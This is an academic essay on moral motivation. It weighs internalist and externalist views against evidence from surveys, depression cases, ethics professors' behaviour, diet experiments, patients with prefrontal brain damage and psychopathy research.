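*In the Thick of Moral Motivation* tries to explain the difference by distinguishing two kinds of belief. A thin belief just represents something as true. A thick belief also involves, for example, liking or endorsing what is believed, or acting in ways that make sense if it is true. In one experiment, participants read about Michael, who makes sandwiches for the minimum wage and was once scrupulously honest. After years of disrespect, he no longer has any motivation to be honest, and he lies about his overtime whenever he can get away with it. Only 17 per cent said that Michael *believes* he ought to tell the truth, but 76 per cent said that *at least on some level* he *thinks*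 so. When the story added that he knew of no morally valid reason against honesty, the figures were 16 and 55 per cent.

People don't agree with just any claim that contains the words "on some level". Only 6 per cent said that a politician who had always served the rich thought, on some level, that he ought to help the poor. But adding these words probably affects people's answers more than changing "believes" to "thinks". Shields found that people strongly agreed that an amoralist *knows* she shouldn't take advantage of a mistaken price (an average of 6.0 on a seven-point scale) but mostly denied that she *thinks* so (an average of 2.7).

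*In the Thick of Moral Motivation* concludes that the dispute is merely verbal, since internalists are right about thick belief and externalists about thin belief. But if thick belief includes a disposition to act, externalists can readily grant that thick moral beliefs motivate, and say that Patrick's thin belief is all they meant by a moral judgement. Expressivists will answer that it isn't a moral judgement, because people who argue about right and wrong are disagreeing about what to do, not just about what is true. This disagreement is substantive, and would remain even if everyone used "belief" in the same way.

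Kauppinen (2013), in *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, holds that internalism is true of moral intuitions but not of moral beliefs. On this view, Patrick may believe that he ought to help without having the intuition that he ought to. Sackris (2021), in *Famine, Affluence, and Amorality*, doubts that moral judgements are all of one kind and share the same connection to motivation. Either view could explain why people respond so differently to small changes in the story.

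The surveys make it harder to maintain that an amoralist is an obvious contradiction, like a married bachelor. But a theory on which he is impossible for some less obvious reason, as the barber is, could be true however many respondents disagreed. We also can't learn from a survey whether anyone is actually like Patrick or Anna, because their thoughts and motives are stipulated in the stories. Jesse Prinz, whose chapter Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also discusses, accordingly treats internalism as a psychological thesis and thinks that intuitions about cases need empirical support.

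## Depression, and ethicists who eat meat

Svavarsdóttir's Patrick says he gave up trying to live by moral standards long ago, and internalists can suspect he never took them very seriously. That suspicion is less plausible about someone who lived by her moral judgements for years and then stopped because she was ill or exhausted.

In "Desiring the Bad" (1979), Michael Stocker describes a politician who once cared a great deal about improving other people's lives. He is now worn out and no longer cares much, but he still thinks that he could help people and that it would be good to do so. Stocker suggests that tiredness, illness or despair can weaken someone's wish to pursue a good without making it seem any less good.

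Stocker was attacking the general view that people want whatever they believe to be good, so his example isn't quite a counterexample to motivational internalism. The politician may think that helping would be good, but that he has done his share and isn't obliged to do more. Alfred Mele's example in "Internalist Moral Cognitivism and Listlessness" (1996) does involve a belief about obligation. A woman has helped her ailing uncle for years because she believes she is morally required to. Her husband and children then die in a plane crash, and she becomes clinically depressed. In a passage quoted in Lee Overton's 1997 commentary on the paper, Mele suggests that she may still hold this belief, but that she "now is utterly unmotivated to assist him".

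The usual replies to the amoralist don't work here. Hare's amoralist says "wrong" and means only what other people call wrong, but the woman wasn't reporting other people's standards during the years she looked after her uncle. Smith compares the amoralist to a blind woman who uses colour words reliably, but if people need moral motivation to master the word "ought", Mele's woman has had plenty of it. An internalist who still denied that she understands the word would have to say she stopped understanding it after the crash, although she uses it just as she did before.

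### Is the motive gone or only weak?

An unconditional internalist can instead say that she still has some motivation to help, but not enough to get her out of the house now that everything takes so much effort. We could test this by making helping almost effortless. Suppose a neighbour rings and offers to take the uncle his dinner if she will just say yes. If she says yes for his sake, she had some motivation all along. Mele intends her to be someone who wouldn't say yes for his sake, but many real people with depression probably would.

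Cholbi (2011), in *Depression, listlessness, and moral motivation*, argues that such listlessness counts against internalism only if real clinical depression produces it, and that the evidence doesn't show that it does. The first claim seems too strict. Internalists say the link between judgement and motivation is necessary, so even an imaginary illness would refute them if it were possible. But most of us probably find Mele's woman believable because she reminds us of people who really are depressed. If their moral motives are usually weakened rather than absent, we have less reason to be confident that such motives could disappear altogether.

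Mele also draws a broader conclusion against philosophers who think that a moral belief is itself a motivating state. Listlessness could presumably remove the motivation that accompanies any moral belief. If a belief can survive without the motivation, the motivation was never part of it, and these philosophers would have to say that the belief was never a moral one. It would follow that perhaps nobody has ever believed that he was morally required to do anything, which is absurd. They could reply that the woman's old belief didn't survive and that a similar one with no motivating force replaced it, but nothing in her story suggests this.

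Overton doubts that the depressed woman's moral outlook is as intact as it seems. In Overton's view, the woman keeps her old moral beliefs and can work out what follows from them, but she can no longer form new ones in the usual way, by drawing on her own sense of what people owe one another. We wouldn't ask someone in her state to help with a difficult moral problem. Overton therefore wants internalists to make their claim about the act of judging, which creates both the belief and the motivation, rather than about the belief that remains. Overton may be right about severe depression. But the woman's verdict that she ought to help her uncle is still sincere and her own, and an internalism that didn't apply to past verdicts would leave out most of people's moral opinions.

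Her case doesn't support every kind of externalism, however. Humean externalists think she has lost a desire, separate from her moral belief, that had been moving her all along. Swartzer (2015), in *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression*, argues that to infer this from depression, they must assume that a state that sometimes fails to move people can't be a motivating state, and that this assumption would count against desires too. A depressed man may want to see his friends and still not answer the phone, so on this assumption his desire isn't a motivating state either. The woman's moral belief may therefore have moved her on its own while she was well, as Shafer-Landau would say.

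Depression is also awkward for Williams's view of reasons. Most of us think that the depressed woman still has a reason to help her uncle because he is ill, but according to Williams she has one only if sound deliberation from her existing motives could lead her to help him. Williams could reply that she still has her affection for her uncle, although it doesn't currently affect what she does. He would then have to include in her motivational set attitudes that don't currently move her at all.

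### "Motivated unless not"

Conditional internalists can accept Mele's description of the woman. They say that depression has disrupted her rationality or normal functioning, and that they never claimed moral judgements motivate people in that condition. On Korsgaard's account, she would be truly irrational, because she recognises a reason and doesn't respond to it.

This invites Roskies's charge that conditional internalism is trivial. If "normal" just means "in a state in which moral judgements motivate", the theory is only the claim that people are motivated by their moral judgements unless they aren't. A drug company could similarly claim that its sleeping pill works for every normal patient by classifying anyone who stays awake as abnormal.

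To avoid this, conditional internalists have to describe the condition so that we can tell whether someone meets it without first checking whether her moral judgements move her. This seems possible for Mele's woman. She probably also thinks she ought to eat properly, open her post and see a dentist, and does none of these things. If so, something has gone wrong with how her judgements lead to action in general, and we can see this without looking at her moral judgements.

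But Patrick shows no sign of this problem. He seems to manage his own affairs well, and only morality fails to move him. So if conditional internalists use a general breakdown of this kind to explain why the woman isn't a counterexample, Patrick still looks like one. If they then count indifference to morality as an abnormality in itself, they face the charge of triviality again.

Smith's version has a better answer, because it gives a reason to think that Patrick is irrational. Smith (1997), in another commentary on Mele's paper, says that for conditional internalists, the belief that an act is morally required is by its nature a "rational cause" of a desire to do it. On his analysis, the woman believes that she would want to help her uncle if she were fully rational, so her lack of any desire to help makes her incoherent. People can be incoherent in the same way about their health or their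 careers, so Smith hasn't defined rationality in terms of moral motivation. But his answer depends on his analysis of moral judgement. Patrick is incoherent only if, in agreeing that he has an obligation, he also believes that he would want to help if he were fully rational, and he may well not believe that.

An internalist who appeals to psychological normality has a different problem. Suppose doctors identified depression by its effects on sleep, appetite and concentration, and then found that people without any such disorder were always moved to some degree by their moral judgements. This finding would be important and non-trivial, but it would be about human beings as they happen to be, while internalists claim that the link between moral judgement and motivation is necessary.

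Smith warns conditional internalists that Mele's argument threatens them too. Mele imagines a planet where most adults have a standing desire to do what morality requires, and can't act morally without it. A woman there becomes so depressed that she loses this desire, but lie detectors, brain scans and behavioural tests all suggest that she still has her moral beliefs. Smith imagines another woman there who has the same beliefs and lack of motivation but is perfectly rational. He thinks that if Mele's story refutes unconditional internalism, this one refutes the conditional kind. He adds that internalists of both kinds should have objected at the start, because they don't think people need a general desire to do right before their moral beliefs can move them.

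But the second woman is less believable than the first. A brain scan might show that someone lacks a desire, but it couldn't show that lacking it is rational, and conditional internalists deny that it is. So someone can consistently accept Mele's example and reject Smith's.

### What ethics professors eat

Most people who don't live up to their moral judgements aren't ill. Ethics professors are good subjects for studying this failure because they think about right and wrong for a living. For *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) sent a questionnaire in early 2009 to 980 professors at universities in five American states. They received 573 replies, from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. The professors rated kinds of behaviour on a nine-point scale from "very morally bad" to "very morally good", then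 answered questions about their own behaviour.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Said they ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Said they never ate it | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Rated not being a registered organ donor as bad | 60% | 56% | 42% |
| Said their driving licence showed they were a donor | 68% | 65% | 69% |

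Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to disapprove of eating meat, but the groups differed only marginally in whether they reported eating it at their last evening meal. Ethicists were also the least likely to say that a typical professor needn't give anything to charity, but they reported giving about the same share of their income as professors outside philosophy (3.7 and 3.6 per cent, excluding those who gave nothing).

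Schwitzgebel and Rust consider several explanations of such results. One is that ethical reflection leads people to discover moral truths that then have no effect on their behavior. This explanation fits the answers about the last evening meal fairly well, but not the larger number of ethicists who said they never ate meat.

The professors' opinions did correlate with what they ate. Only 27 per cent of the ethicists who disapproved of eating meat had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 52 per cent of the other ethicists. But we can't tell which came first. Some professors may have given up meat because they thought it was bad, while others may have decided it was acceptable because they didn't want to give it up. In a blog post about the survey, Schwitzgebel (2010) adds that strict vegetarians account for most of the correlation. Among professors who ate some meat, opinions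 had little to do with how much they ate.

It is also unclear how many of these people thought they were doing wrong. The ethicists' average rating for eating meat was 4.0, on a scale where 5 was neutral and 3 was "somewhat morally bad". Someone can think a habit is slightly bad, as many people think gossip is, without judging that she must give it up.

Most of these figures rely on what professors said about themselves, and some of their answers were too flattering. Among people who said they ate meat at one meal a week, 21 per cent had eaten it the evening before. If their answers had been accurate, the figure would have been at most 14 per cent, or one in seven.

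For one kind of behaviour, Schwitzgebel and Rust didn't have to take the professors' word. They sent them up to three emails that seemed to come from students. Professors who thought it bad not to answer students consistently replied to 63 per cent of these, and the rest replied to 61 per cent. Of 122 professors who said that they answered every student email, and who had received all three, only 31 per cent answered all three. (Some professors later said that they had counted only students whose names they recognised.)

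Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They too found that ethicists behaved no better overall than other professors, and on some issues ethicists had more lenient views. Vegetarianism was the exception, since ethicists disapproved of eating meat more strongly and reported eating less of it.

Hou, Ding and Yu (2022), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, ran the survey in mainland China, where the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Shouren had taught that a person who doesn't act on the truth doesn't really know it. Only about 8 per cent of the professors they contacted replied, and just five of the 368 respondents thought eating meat was bad, so the study is weak evidence about people who eat meat against their own judgement. The professors agreed slightly on average (5.95 on a nine-point scale) that believing an act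 wrong is sufficient motivation to act accordingly, but this claim is stronger than the one internalists make.

### Batson's coin

C. Daniel Batson and his colleagues studied conflicts between fairness and self-interest in a series of experiments in the late 1990s. Each student had to assign one task to herself and the other to a second participant, who would think that chance had decided. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull and offered nothing. Between 70 and 80 per cent of the students took the better task, but fewer than one in ten said afterwards that this was the most moral thing to do.

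In another version, students read that most people think a coin toss is fairest, and they received a coin. About half tossed it in private. Of those, 85 to 90 per cent gave themselves the better task, though a fair toss would have given it to only about half. Some of the experiments had only around twenty participants, but the pattern recurred, even when labels on the coin made it clear who had won. When students sat in front of a mirror after a reminder about fairness, only half of those who tossed the coin gave themselves the better task.

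Hou and colleagues cite Batson's work as evidence that people want to appear moral even to themselves. This would explain why students bothered to toss a coin whose result they were going to ignore. Internalists should therefore be careful not to mistake a wish to seem fair for motivation to be fair, since the two can look alike until the student sees the result. Still, some of the students who cheated may have really wanted to be fair but wanted the raffle tickets more.

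### A class on the ethics of meat

Surveys can't show what happens when people change their minds. For *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) therefore ran an experiment in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. Some discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat and the others covered charitable giving. Students in the meat groups read an essay by James Rachels in favour of vegetarianism, discussed it for fifty minutes and could watch an optional film. The assignment wasn't fully random, because the researchers could sort students between paired groups nearly at random only in the spring term.

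About a week later, 43 per cent of the students in the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent in the charity groups. The researchers obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. In the meat groups, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while in the charity groups it stayed at 52 per cent. If we include snacks and drinks, the share in the meat groups fell from 28 to 25 per cent. Cokelet and Singer had expected students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel had expected no detectable change because of what he had found about ethics professors.

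Vegetarians had led all the discussions about meat, so the students may have been responding to their teachers rather than to the arguments. Students also received $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, but only a third used them, and 90 per cent of the voucher users in each group bought meat or fish.

The researchers ran a second experiment in 2019, with teachers who had various diets. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports that meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent of the larger purchases among students who took the class, and didn't fall in a comparison group that hadn't taken it. The fall was similar whether or not the teacher was vegetarian.

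This time, half the discussion groups watched a film with footage from factory farms. The film made no detectable difference to how many students thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical. But meat fell from 51 to 37 per cent of the larger purchases among students who had seen the film, and from 50 to 47 per cent among the rest. Each group had only about fifty students with receipts, so this difference may not be reliable. If it is real, the film gave students a motive that their new moral judgement didn't. Perhaps they could now picture the animals, much as Huck could hear Jim calling after him from the raft.

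It is also unclear how long such changes last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante in which 215 economics students at another Californian college learnt about the effects of meat on the climate and health. The share of their meals containing meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year.

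### Predicting what people will do

Internalists can accept all these findings. Failing to act on a moral judgment doesn't show that someone had no motivation to act on it. Internalists claim that a student who thinks eating meat is wrong has some motivation to avoid it, but she may still buy a chicken sandwich because she has a stronger motivation to buy it. Even the professors' emails are compatible with internalism, since professors who feel a slight duty to reply may still leave nearly all such emails unanswered when their inboxes are full. But the students who bought less meat don't confirm internalism, because externalists would expect the same of people who already wanted to do right or cared about animals.

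The findings matter more to someone who wants to predict what people will do from what they say is right. In the second class experiment, meat was in 35 per cent of the larger purchases by students who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical, and in 50 per cent of those by other students. A student's opinion therefore helped somewhat in predicting what they bought. Among students who said they would give up factory-farmed meat for the next month, or eat it at most once a week, the figure was 32 per cent, only slightly lower than among those who called it unethical. Knowing whether the professors thought it bad to leave students' emails unanswered did not help predict whether they would reply.

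## Brain damage and psychopathy

Neurologists have studied people who seem to have lost much of their moral motivation because of damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. These patients interest externalists because they can still say what is right.

### Patient EVR

*Impaired social response reversal* (2000) describes a man known as EVR as probably the best-documented patient with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reports that he was prudent and responsible until the age of 35, when surgery to remove a brain tumour damaged this area on both sides. Afterwards he was too unreliable and disorganised to keep a job. He started an ill-advised business and went bankrupt, his long marriage ended, he took up briefly with a disreputable partner, and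 he finally had to move in with his parents. Yet he did as well as other people, or better, on nearly every standard test of language, intelligence and attention.

EVR also did well on tests of moral reasoning. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio gave him dilemmas such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Lawrence Kohlberg's scale ranks people by how they justify their answers, with fear of punishment at the bottom and general principles at the top. EVR scored at least as high as most adults.

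His physical reactions were less normal. When something startles or upsets us, we sweat slightly, which makes our skin conduct electricity better. Damasio, Tranel and Damasio (1990), in *Individuals with sociopathic behavior caused by frontal damage fail to respond autonomically*, measured this change in patients with ventromedial damage. The patients responded normally to a loud noise, but their response to emotionally charged pictures was much weaker than in healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere in the brain.

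Damasio and colleagues suggest that when most of us consider doing something, we relive a little of the bodily feeling that went with similar situations in the past, and this feeling discourages or encourages us. They think the patients have lost these signals. Results from a gambling game seem to support this. Players draw cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run, though nobody can keep an exact count of the gains and losses. Healthy players begin to sweat before they reach for a bad deck, and they gradually learn to avoid it. The patients don't sweat beforehand, and they keep choosing the bad decks.

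### Are the patients really unmoved?

Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, dismisses weaker kinds of internalism as trivial and uses patients with brain damage to argue against the unconditional kind. These patients make the usual moral judgements, but neither their skin responses nor their conduct suggests that the judgements move them.

This evidence for a missing motive is indirect, and the philosophers Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine reply that the patients may be motivated. Dry palms show that someone lacks a certain kind of arousal, but people can be motivated without it, as most are when they pay their gas bills.

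Some of the patients' behaviour also suggests that they aren't wholly indifferent to fairness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Schneider and Koenigs report that patients with ventromedial damage refuse unfair offers more often than other people do, although it costs them money. This may just be bad temper, since such damage makes people irritable. But if a man is angry because an offer is unfair, his judgement that it is unfair does seem to move him. However, these patients also share less money with strangers and are less reliable about repaying it. Perhaps they respond to unfairness mainly when they are its victims.

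Kennett and Fine also point out that the patients' moral judgements, at least in the laboratory, are third-personal, about what somebody in a story should do. Internalists make their claim about a person who judges that *she* ought to do something now. Damasio recounts that EVR once listed many sensible ways to handle a social problem, then remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. If EVR never reached a verdict about what he himself ought to do, his case doesn't show that someone can reach such a verdict and be unmoved by it.

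This explains trouble with open-ended choices well, but it works less well for simple obligations. A man who thinks people should repay their debts, and knows he has one, needs little further reasoning to conclude that he should repay it, and EVR reasons well. However, the familiar facts of EVR's life don't include a clear example of this kind. They mostly show foolishness, such as the failed business, and someone can be foolish without having made any moral judgement. To refute unconditional internalism with EVR, we would want an occasion on which he said he was morally required to do something and then showed no inclination to do it.

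### Do they believe what they say?

Michael Cholbi defends internalism against Roskies by doubting that patients with ventromedial frontal damage believe the moral claims they agree to. He grants that they make moral judgements, understand moral concepts and reason normally, and that they aren't moved. Roskies answers him in detail in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* (2006).

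Cholbi argues that people can reason about morality without moral beliefs, because they need only accept conditionals such as "If enslaving human beings is wrong, then so is selling them." An atheist can similarly work out what follows from a religious doctrine. Roskies replies that the patients also answer questions like "Is it wrong to sell human beings?", which they can't do from the conditional unless they also hold that slavery is wrong. Cholbi might say that they merely suppose it. But the patients had ordinary moral beliefs before they were injured, so he would have to explain how a brain injury turned each of these beliefs into a supposition with the same content.

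Cholbi also argues that a person believes something only if she behaves as people who believe it characteristically do. If "characteristically" means that all believers must behave that way, he is assuming internalism. If it means only that most of them do, the patients may be exceptions.

His most unusual argument is that the patients can't tell what they themselves believe, because they are bad at telling what other people believe. Roskies replies that Fermat could hardly have attributed belief in his last theorem to anyone else, but presumably knew that he believed it himself. The patients also pass the standard tests of whether someone understands that others can have false beliefs. They have trouble working out what people feel, for instance whether a tactless remark has embarrassed somebody.

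That trouble may matter more than Roskies allows. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) compared 20 patients with ventromedial damage, nine with damage higher up and to the side, and 23 healthy volunteers. Only the ventromedial patients were worse than the healthy volunteers at interpreting nonverbal signs of emotion. So a patient may sincerely believe that he shouldn't humiliate people but fail to notice that he is humiliating his sister. He would be morally blind on that occasion, and his lack of motivation would need no special explanation.

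Later experiments have also weakened the claim that the patients answer moral questions as other people do. According to Schneider and Koenigs, they are more willing than others to approve of harming one person at close quarters in order to save several. They also judge failed attempts to harm someone more leniently. These are unusual cases, and nothing suggests that the patients think cheating or theft is fine. But the injury seems to have affected their moral judgments as well as their feelings.

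*Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* (2017) suggests that the patients' judgements about what they ought to do are weaker than other people's, and that their motivation is correspondingly weaker. Internalists could easily accept that. It would help to know how confidently the patients hold their moral views, since a patient who was certain he owed his brother an apology but had no inclination to make one would not fit this account.

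### Early and late damage

Roskies thinks that people need the ventromedial cortex to acquire moral concepts, but not to keep or use them. She compares it to the hippocampus, because patients with hippocampal damage can't form new memories of facts and events but still know who they are and where they grew up. The ventromedial cortex also normally connects moral thinking to emotion and motivation. If an injury cuts this connection in an adult, the person's moral beliefs should survive but no longer have their usual effects.

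This would also explain why early damage seems to be worse. Schneider and Koenigs describe a boy, J.P., whose frontal lobes were abnormal from birth. He had average intelligence, but he lied constantly, stole cars, got into fights and was expelled from school. In a 2014 study, patients with early damage approved of self-serving violence that patients with adult damage rejected. On this evidence, an injury that leaves an adult closer to indifferent may leave a child morally blind.

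If Roskies is right, moral beliefs motivate people because of how human brains happen to be connected, not by necessity. That counts against unconditional internalism, but other internalists can accept most of it. Deferred internalists can say that EVR's judgements count as moral because they used to move him. Conditional internalists can point out that his trouble, like that of Mele's depressed woman, isn't confined to morality. Patients with this kind of damage keep drawing from losing decks of cards, and in one experiment they kept choosing foods they were already full of. Conditional internalists would find it harder to explain a real person like Patrick, who looked after his own interests and was unmoved only by other people's.

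### Who counts as a psychopath

Many philosophers think that psychopaths can grasp moral reasons without being moved by them. Denham (2011), in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, retells the psychologist Elton McNeil's account of his friend Dan, who had a successful career in the media. At school Dan went to his best friend's funeral and realised that he felt nothing. That night he worked out that he wouldn't miss his parents either, and went to sleep. As an adult he was charming and deceitful, and he talked about morality as easily as anyone.

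Researchers usually diagnose psychopathy with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. An assessor interviews the person, reads his file, and scores him zero, one or two on each of twenty features, such as superficial charm, pathological lying, impulsiveness, callousness, lack of remorse and juvenile delinquency. The usual threshold in North America is 30 points out of 40, and some European researchers use a lower one.

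The checklist creates two difficulties for philosophers. Lack of remorse is one of the features that earn points, so people with high scores will tend to lack remorse simply because of how the checklist is scored. And a man could reach 30 without scoring any points for callousness or lack of remorse, if he scored highly enough on the rest. That would be unusual, but it means that "psychopath" in a research paper does not always mean "person who doesn't care about others".

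### The moral/conventional task

The most influential evidence that psychopaths don't understand morality comes from a test that psychologists first designed for children. The experimenter describes some acts that hurt people, such as hitting another child, and others that only break a convention, such as talking in class. She asks whether each act is permissible, how serious it is, why it is wrong, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Children as young as three tend to say that the teacher's permission would make it all right to talk but not to hit.

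James Blair (1995) gave the task to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. The other offenders drew the usual distinction, but most of the psychopaths did not. They said that breaking a convention, like hurting someone, would be wrong even if the authorities allowed it. One might have expected them instead to treat hitting a child as a mere breach of the rules. Blair suggested that they wanted to show how well they had learnt the rules because they hoped to be released.

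If so, we learn very little from the result about what they understood. Even if they answered honestly, someone can think it is always wrong to talk in class and still see that violence is wrong. The psychopaths' explanations are more revealing. Denham reports that they were much less likely than the others to say that hurting someone is wrong because of what it does to the victim. They said that it wasn't the done thing, or that it would disrupt the class.

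Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) redesigned the task so that prisoners would gain nothing by calling every act seriously wrong. They told 109 prisoners that people consider half of the acts on a list wrong even without a rule against them, and asked the prisoners to identify those acts. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the prisoners did, but intelligence and some components of psychopathy were related to their performance. Aharoni and his colleagues concluded that the data are insufficient to show that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

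A prisoner who knows what most people think could sort the acts in the redesigned task correctly even if none of them seemed wrong to him. He would be making moral judgements only in R. M. Hare's "inverted commas" sense. A psychopath who passes may therefore still be morally blind. One who failed Blair's version may have understood the acts well enough and been trying to impress the staff.

### Knowing right from wrong and not caring

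Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010) stated their conclusion in the title of their paper, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. They gave 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people moral dilemmas in which someone could harm one person for the sake of a greater good. All three groups were less willing to permit the harm when it required physical contact, and the psychopaths showed the same pattern of answers as the other two groups.

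Cima and her colleagues tested only 14 psychopaths, so they could easily have missed a modest difference. A bigger problem for our purposes is that they didn't measure whether the psychopaths cared. They inferred that they didn't from what psychopaths are like and what these men had done. But a man who commits a robbery may have had some motive not to, so "don't care" might mean only that they care too little to hold back.

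Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld (2018) combined the results of 23 studies with 4,376 participants. People with higher psychopathy scores tended to give more unusual answers to moral dilemmas and to do slightly worse on tests of moral reasoning, but the correlations were only about 0.16 and 0.10. Psychopathy scores therefore accounted for less than three per cent of the variation in answers to dilemmas and about one per cent of the variation in moral reasoning. If psychopaths were simply unable to tell right from wrong, we would expect a much stronger relationship. However, a weak correlation across thousands of people is compatible with a severe deficit in a few of them, and dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five are a poor test of whether someone understands why he shouldn't rob his neighbour.

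Recent reviewers doubt the diagnosis itself. In a 2020 systematic review, Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths found that research doesn't support the common belief that people with high checklist scores have no conscience. In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), Larsen argues more broadly that the evidence has failed to support the diagnosis. If they are right, philosophers who write about "the psychopath" are often describing an imaginary person, like Svavarsdóttir's Patrick, and can't claim scientific evidence that such a person exists.

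The evidence seems too weak to show either that psychopaths in general are morally blind or that any of them is wholly indifferent.

### Blind to suffering

Denham defends a view on which we shouldn't expect to find one of these failings without the other. The view comes from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. In *The Sovereignty of Good*, she held that we see what morality requires only by paying "just and loving" attention to other people, and that someone who sees it properly is drawn to act on it.

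Denham explains this with an example about pictures. Some people with brain damage can see the lines and colours on a canvas but can't see that they form a bowl of fruit. Such a person could in principle give the right answers by using an enormous rule book that listed which arrangements of lines depict which objects, but he still wouldn't see the fruit. Denham thinks psychopaths often judge in this rule-book way when they say it is wrong to hurt people.

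On Denham's account, most of us represent another person's distress partly as it is for her, so some of its unpleasantness carries over to us. A psychopath can know that his victim is frightened, and even exploit her fear, but his thought of it carries none of that unpleasantness. Denham calls him a "distress egocentrist". He needn't be inconsistent or irrational, but he misses the ordinary fact of what other people's suffering is like for them.

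Some evidence besides Blair's task supports this. In several experiments psychopaths had difficulty recognising sad faces and voices, and the most emotionally detached were bad at telling when someone would feel guilt or shame. Denham uses these results against an argument for externalism based on a contrast between psychopathy and autism. Blair found that autistic children distinguished moral from conventional rules as well as other children did, and reacted physically to pictures of people in distress, although they did badly on tests of understanding others' beliefs. Psychopaths seemed to show the reverse pattern. Shaun Nichols and other externalists inferred that moral motivation comes from a separate emotional mechanism rather than from understanding other minds. Denham replies that the autistic children could understand other people's desires and simple emotions, while the psychopaths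 were bad at identifying the feelings that matter most to morality. So neither group shows that understanding and feeling are independent.

This gives internalists an account of what an unmoved person might be failing to see, which they lacked in Patrick's case. But the account may not be as independent of motivation as they need. According to Denham, the psychopath's thought of suffering lacks, among other things, the motivating force that suffering has for the sufferer. An externalist can agree that he lacks this force and say that this is just another way of describing his indifference.

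Denham's account also covers only some moral judgements. Dan might fail to grasp what his friend's death was like for the friend's mother, but he doesn't need empathy to see that it is wrong to cheat on his taxes or jump a queue. If he sincerely judged that he ought to pay his taxes but felt no inclination to, it is unclear what he would be blind to.

### Half a capacity

Victor Kumar argues in *Psychopathy and internalism* (2016) that both sides rely on their own definitions of moral judgement. Internalists deny that psychopaths make moral judgements because psychopaths aren't moved by what they call wrong, while externalists accept that they do because they call things wrong. Kumar suggests investigating moral judgement as chemists investigated water, by finding out what ordinary moral judgements have in common. He thinks that people who judge an act morally wrong typically treat its wrongness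 as serious, general, objective and independent of authority. Motivation isn't on this list, so the list doesn't favour either side.

By this standard, Kumar thinks, psychopaths' capacity for moral judgement is impaired but not absent. They make what he calls "proto moral judgments". They are therefore not counterexamples to internalism, which is about people who actually make moral judgements. But he doesn't think they support internalism either, because it can't explain why their judgement is impaired in the way it is.

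This seems the most sensible reading of the mixed results, and it avoids deciding whether every psychopath "really" understands. A child of two or a man with early dementia may also half understand that something is wrong. But this reading depends on the impairment being real. If psychopaths in general do as well as Aharoni's prisoners did, and aren't just reporting what others think, some of them may fully meet Kumar's standard, and we would have to ask again whether they are moved.

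### Whether we can blame them

In courts and in ordinary life, people care more about whether a psychopath deserves blame than about internalism. David Shoemaker argues that psychopaths' emotional deficiency makes them insensitive to moral reasons and therefore not criminally responsible. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, objects that each of the key terms in this argument is ambiguous. On Finlay's reading, the empirical evidence is against Shoemaker if he uses the terms in the same sense throughout, and his conclusion doesn't follow if he doesn't.

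Other philosophers set the evidence aside and stipulate a psychopath who is rational but can't see other people's interests as reasons. *Psychopaths and Symmetry* (Talbert, 2021) describes three views of him. Gary Watson thinks he can be cruel, because he acts deliberately and may fully endorse the pain he causes. But Watson doesn't think it makes sense to hold him to moral demands, or to resent him for ignoring them. Dana Nelkin thinks he isn't cruel. Talbert thinks he can be cruel and can properly be resented.

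Nelkin imagines a man with the same incapacity who enjoys seeing other people have a good time, much as he enjoys beer and car chases. He gives them pleasure, but he does nothing for their sake, so he isn't kind. Nelkin argues that, by the same reasoning, a psychopath who enjoys other people's pain isn't cruel. He fails to respect his victims, as a hungry animal would, but he doesn't *dis*respect them.

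Talbert replies that we might still feel something like gratitude to the cheerful man, because he is attracted to what we think people should be attracted to. And unlike an animal, the psychopath weighs reasons and concludes that his victim's pain doesn't count. The victim has good grounds to resent that conclusion, even if he can't put it in moral terms. This argument is persuasive if he has considered her pain and dismissed it, but less so if the question could never occur to him.

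It may also matter what he could have done about his incapacity. *Moral Appraisal for Everyone* compares such people to a bad cook who can't taste why pasta water needs salt. He can still follow a recipe when he cooks for guests, and if the recipe has a misprint, the bland pasta may not be his fault. Similarly, we can ask whether it was reasonable to expect someone to respond to a moral reason, given what he can appreciate, and this may include expecting him to take other people's word for it. A psychopath who knows that everyone else thinks it wrong to hurt people has heard this advice many times.

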